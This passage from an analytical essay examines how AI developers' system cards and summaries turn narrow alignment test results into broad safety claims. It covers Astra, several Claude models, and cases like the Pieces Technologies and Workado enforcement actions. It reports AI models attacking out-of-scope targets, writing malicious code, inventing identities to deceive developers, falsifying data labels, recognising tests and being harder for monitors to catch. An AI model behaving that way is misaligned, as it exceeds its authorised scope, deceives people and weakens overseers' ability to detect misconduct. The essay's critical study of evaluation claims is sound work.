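These results strongly support the narrower claim that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned them. The six tests also cover quite different situations, and Astra did better on all of them.

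The last row is closest to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue it with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as severe, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the flags are independent, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the reduction is between about 30 and 69 per cent.

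But the monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the reasoning the model writes before acting, and Astra puts less incriminating material there, according to the overview's fifth point. Fewer flags could therefore mean fewer bad actions, or bad actions that are harder to spot. If the two models had misbehaved equally often and the monitor had caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions, it would have had to catch only 42 per cent of Astra's to produce these figures. A fall that large seems unlikely, because the monitor also saw what the models did, and OpenAI bases its finding that Astra can evade monitors largely on tests in which it told the model to do so. The honeypot result doesn't depend on written reasoning. Still, the fifth point's "monitorability has decreased" affects how to interpret the third point's "roughly half as many flags", and the overview doesn't connect them.

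### Outside tests of the same model

According to the same third point, Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". The UK AI Security Institute tested something very similar by giving Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In some runs, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

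Astra never attacked the honeypot in OpenAI's test, but it went out of scope in 12 per cent of the institute's runs under the vaguer instructions. Both tests check whether the model stays within its authorised scope, so the difference suggests that at least one of them is a poor measure of this in general. The institute's comparison also found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to make out-of-scope attacks. OpenAI's card includes the institute's figures for Astra alone, though OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it wrote the overview. The institute's test may exaggerate the danger, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated.

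Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulation, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believes the low rates are not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. The OpenAI card includes this judgement, but the overview doesn't.

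### From "better" to "good enough"

OpenAI writes in the card that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions, and that these results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This comparison supports releasing Astra only if the older model was safe enough, or if the improvement was big enough to make up for the older model's faults. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot more than half the time. Doing better than that doesn't establish that Astra meets any fixed standard. Astra is also better at hacking, so each lapse could do more damage.

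OpenAI has other grounds for the release, including new monitoring of all external use of the model with tools. To make a full argument, OpenAI would have to say how much protection the monitoring adds when the model has become better at evading monitors. OpenAI says that nothing can substitute for the alignment of the model itself in a large public release, so the case for release still depends mostly on the comparison.

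OpenAI is much more careful about individual tests in the card. It writes that the honeypot result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", and that the test covers only two planted services. It calls the whole set of results "some evidence" that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Six days after the release, it expanded on these limits in the alignment section. The card's copy of the third point now ends with a sentence directing readers to the limitations, including those from evaluation awareness. The separate overview page has the same paragraph without that sentence, so people who read only the overview miss the warning.

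### "Very low" alignment risk

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assesses the model's overall alignment risk as very low. Regulators need an absolute assessment like this, but much of Anthropic's argument for it is a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. It also cites what it observed of Opus 5's covert capabilities, meaning the model's ability to act unnoticed.

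Reusing an assessment in this way is reasonable when two models are very similar, and it saves testers from repeating months of work. But the premise about capability only weakly supports a conclusion about alignment, because a model can be less capable than its predecessor and more inclined to misbehave. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the model "showed no new concerning properties". That premise is a test result, so it depends on whether the tests would have found such properties and whether the model behaves the same way outside them. The conclusion could also be wrong if the assessment of Fable 5 was mistaken, and readers have to look up the evidence for that assessment elsewhere.

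Anthropic had argued similarly in May, concluding overall that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model and that catastrophic risks remained low with its current safeguards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic therefore wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8, so the model inherited the risk profile of Mythos Preview.

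A long chain of such comparisons could hide a gradual change. If tests can't detect an increase in risk of less than 20 per cent, five successive models could each pass as "no worse than the last", and the fifth could be nearly two and a half times as risky as the model that Anthropic assessed in full. The remedy is to repeat the full assessment regularly, and Anthropic does publish periodic Risk Reports. It also doesn't always assume that its earlier confidence still holds. In the card for Fable 5.1, published less than six weeks after the one for Opus 5, Anthropic refers to increased uncertainty after incidents in its cyber evaluations.

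The LessWrong post raises three further concerns about the "very low" verdict on Opus 4.8: the doubtful construct validity of the behavioural measures, the model's awareness of tests, and the use of very similar models as judges. The post argues that in some places the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence it can actually give", but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The quoted criticism is also a fair description of the missing steps in the Opus 5 argument.

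Thresholds can also change. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic changed its description of the most serious biological and chemical threat. The threshold had been whether a model could significantly help people who want such weapons. Anthropic replaced it with a higher one, whether the model could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy document but a clarification in the system card. A regulator who compares "below the threshold" in two successive cards could miss that the later claim rules out less.

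Developers sometimes use expert opinion in place of a test. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the next level of danger in automated AI research, and relied on a survey of its employees instead. He agreed with the decision to release the model, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. The survey may be good evidence, since the employees use the model all day, but a summary should make clear that it is expert opinion and not a passed evaluation.

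### What the UK institute claims for its tests

The UK AI Security Institute has consistently stated the limits of its tests. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and wrote at the time that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as safe. When the institute described its approach in early 2024, it added that it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release the models it tested.

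The institute gives a similar warning in its summary of its work on Astra. The tests were simulations, so a model may act differently elsewhere, and they covered "a small band of undesired behaviors". The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting, but this finding applies only to the behaviors and simulations it tested. If a developer wrote "the UK government tested our model before release", the statement could be true, but a reader might wrongly suppose that the government had approved the model.

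### What happens in the summary

Short descriptions often make a claim stronger. NIST's August 2026 notice about its draft framework states that TEVV "is used to provide evidence that systems can effectively meet" an organisation's goals while minimising negative impacts. Three days later, *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said that the framework "can verify that an AI system reliably achieves its intended goals". The second notice replaced providing evidence with verifying, and "can effectively meet" with "reliably achieves". The writer was probably just trying to be brief, and the example shows how easily a claim can become stronger even when nobody gains from the change.

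The claim about Astra broadened in a similar way. OpenAI's tests compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier models. The Filipino version of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world, which is also a claim about every other company's models. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports that OpenAI calls Astra its "safest model to date". "Safest" is broader than "better aligned", because safety also depends on what a model can do and whether people can monitor it. OpenAI says Astra has more dangerous hacking abilities than earlier models and is harder to monitor.

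Summaries don't always make a model look better. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* mentioned the gains OpenAI highlighted but treated the safety disclosures as more important, including the finding that Astra is harder to monitor. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a summary in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card made the model look more dangerous. The card's scorecard had the label "Persuasion Score: Medium", but OpenAI explained underneath that the model's text had only "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk and that its voice was low-risk. Samadi thinks the category may spread more easily than the qualification, and this is equally true of a reassuring category.

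Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California's SB 53 "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" about risks, but the law makes those claims easier for officials to read than to check. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, the Attorney General can go to court, and whistleblowers are protected. These provisions are useful for catching lies. However, the law gives no official the right to test the model or see the logs, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

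### Enforcement over test figures

Authorities have acted against companies that used test figures to reassure customers. In September 2024 the Attorney General of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a claim that its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. The Attorney General alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

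By the rule of three, a company would need qualified people to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support that rate. The figure also can't be interpreted without a definition of "severe". The settlement addressed this by requiring Pieces, for five years, either to explain what its advertised metrics meant and how it calculated them or to have an independent auditor assess them. Pieces paid no fine, denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate.

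In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado had advertised 98 per cent accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found 53 per cent, little better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado marketed the tool for blog posts and other general content, although the underlying model had been developed to classify academic writing. A consent order settled the case without a ruling on the allegations and became final that August. It forbids Workado to make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence for them at the time.

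The FTC's complaint is about the gap between test and use, since a figure that holds for essays can be false for blog posts. In both cases, however, the companies allegedly misled customers, and regulators noticed. The disputes were also over numbers, which an investigator can recalculate. A claim such as "better aligned" would be much harder to prosecute, since the company could defend it with six favourable tests.

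### How far the charge holds

Taken literally, the charge that companies pass off tests as proof doesn't fit these documents. OpenAI didn't present Astra as verified, and its card reports the supply-chain attacks, Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion, and the loss of monitorability, all of which a company trying to pass off tests as proof would have left out. Anthropic's record is similar. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the company's periodic reports but found, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August 2026 one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose.

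Officials have also been warned repeatedly about the limits of AI testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and called for independent checks on companies' safety claims. A month later, Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025) reported on a panel discussion where METR's policy director, Chris Painter, explained that current tests look for the arrival of dangerous capabilities and don't prove that a system is safe. California's recommendations of November 2026, which include licensed testers and emergency shutdowns, suggest that the state government does not consider the matter settled.

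A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend, which is that both companies stated conclusions that went further than their tests. In both documents, the missing step was the one that mattered most for the decision to release. Some of the qualifications in the long document did not appear in the short one. At the panel, Anja Kaspersen of the engineering body IEEE noted that technical and policy people often use the same terms with different meanings, which makes it more likely that an official will make assumptions about what is missing.

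None of these cases shows a regulator who was misled by the words themselves. Showing that would require an official decision that treated passed tests as proof of safety, and evidence that a clearer account would have changed the decision. Stanford HAI asserts that high-stakes decisions about AI regulation "are already being made based on questionable interpretations of benchmark results", but it names no such decision in its summary, and its examples concern claims about what models can do. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Companies send their reports under the EU code to the AI Office without having to publish them in full, and an official who was misled by a summary may never have found out.

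### Better reporting, and the objections

Most proposed remedies would have developers put the evidence next to the claim. For every headline result, a developer could state the claim, the criterion for success, the conditions of the test and what it did not test. Samadi would also have readers see what the result was compared with, the rule behind any threshold, whether safeguards were on, and what uncertainty remains. OpenAI's card contains nearly everything needed to do this for the replayed coding tasks:

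| Item | Entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | Astra takes fewer severe misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal coding work |
| Criterion | Flags at severity 3 or above from an automated monitor |
| Conditions | 54,218 past tasks, final turn only, with simulated tools |
| Result | 34 flags for Astra, 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Not tested | Customers' tasks, long stretches of unsupervised work, and actions that the monitor misses |

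The table is shorter than the paragraph it would replace, and it makes clear that "better aligned" is a summary of several narrower findings. If the developer gave the result for each category the monitor tracks, the table would also show that one of them, searches for credentials, became more frequent in Astra.

One objection to adding five lines to every result is that developers already publish too much to read. The OpenAI card runs to hundreds of thousands of characters, and Mowshowitz complains mildly about having another 186 pages to get through every few months. It would be better to require the full entry only for the handful of conclusions in the overview, which are the ones that officials and journalists repeat.

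The list of what a developer didn't test is also endless, so it can easily turn into boilerplate. "Results may not generalise to all settings" is true of every test, so a regulator learns nothing from it. Developers could instead name the untested conditions most likely to change the result. For the imaginary chat assistant, those would be Hungarian prompts and long conversations. Choosing these conditions takes judgement, and a developer with something to hide will choose harmless ones, so an outside reviewer would need to be able to add to the list.

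Disclosing a gap in testing could help attackers. If a developer announces that nobody has tested its filter in Hungarian, attackers may try Hungarian. SB 53 lets companies redact such details if they describe the kind of information removed, justify the redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the original for five years. A regulator could receive the full entry while the public gets the redacted one, but outsiders would again have to rely on someone else's reading.

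The most serious objection is that strict rules about conclusions may lead companies to stop drawing them. Under SB 53, a developer must publish results but can be penalised for a misleading conclusion, so its lawyers may advise it to publish the results without interpreting them. Regulators would then have to draw the conclusions themselves, knowing less about the model than its developer. The EU code avoids this by requiring the justification as well as the results. The two rules would work better together, because a developer that must give a conclusion and can't mislead has little choice but to explain its reasoning.
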